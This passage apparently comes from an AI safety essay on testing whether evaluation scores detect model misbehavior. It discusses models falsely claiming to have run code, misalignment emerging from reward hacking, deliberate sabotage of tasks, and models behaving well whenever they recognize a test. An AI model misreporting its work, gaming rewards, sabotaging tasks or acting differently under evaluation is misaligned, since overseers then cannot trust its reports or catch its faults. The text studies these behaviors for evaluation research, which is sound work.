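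Kane and colleagues provide a partial check by testing their method on two behaviors that nobody had planted: Gemma 3 27B's tendency to express distress in long conversations, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's tendency to claim that it had run code when it hadn't. For the false claims about code, training 5% of the parameters brought out 64% of the full effect, compared with 0% for two behaviors that an extensive search had not found in Qwen. The method therefore works on at least some natural behavior.

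Researchers can also let misbehavior develop without training it directly. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom studied misalignment that develops after a model learns to cheat on its training tasks. They have released some of their models. An evaluator can't set the rate of misbehavior in such a model in advance, but could measure it and check whether the value scores had moved.

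An evaluator learns more when the scores fail a controlled-rate test than when they pass. If a model openly sabotages 1 task in 100, and the scores don't change even though someone has confirmed the sabotage, the scores are unlikely to detect subtler sabotage at the same rate. Even if the scores do change, a model whose sabotage wasn't planted might still go undetected by behaving well whenever it recognizes a test.
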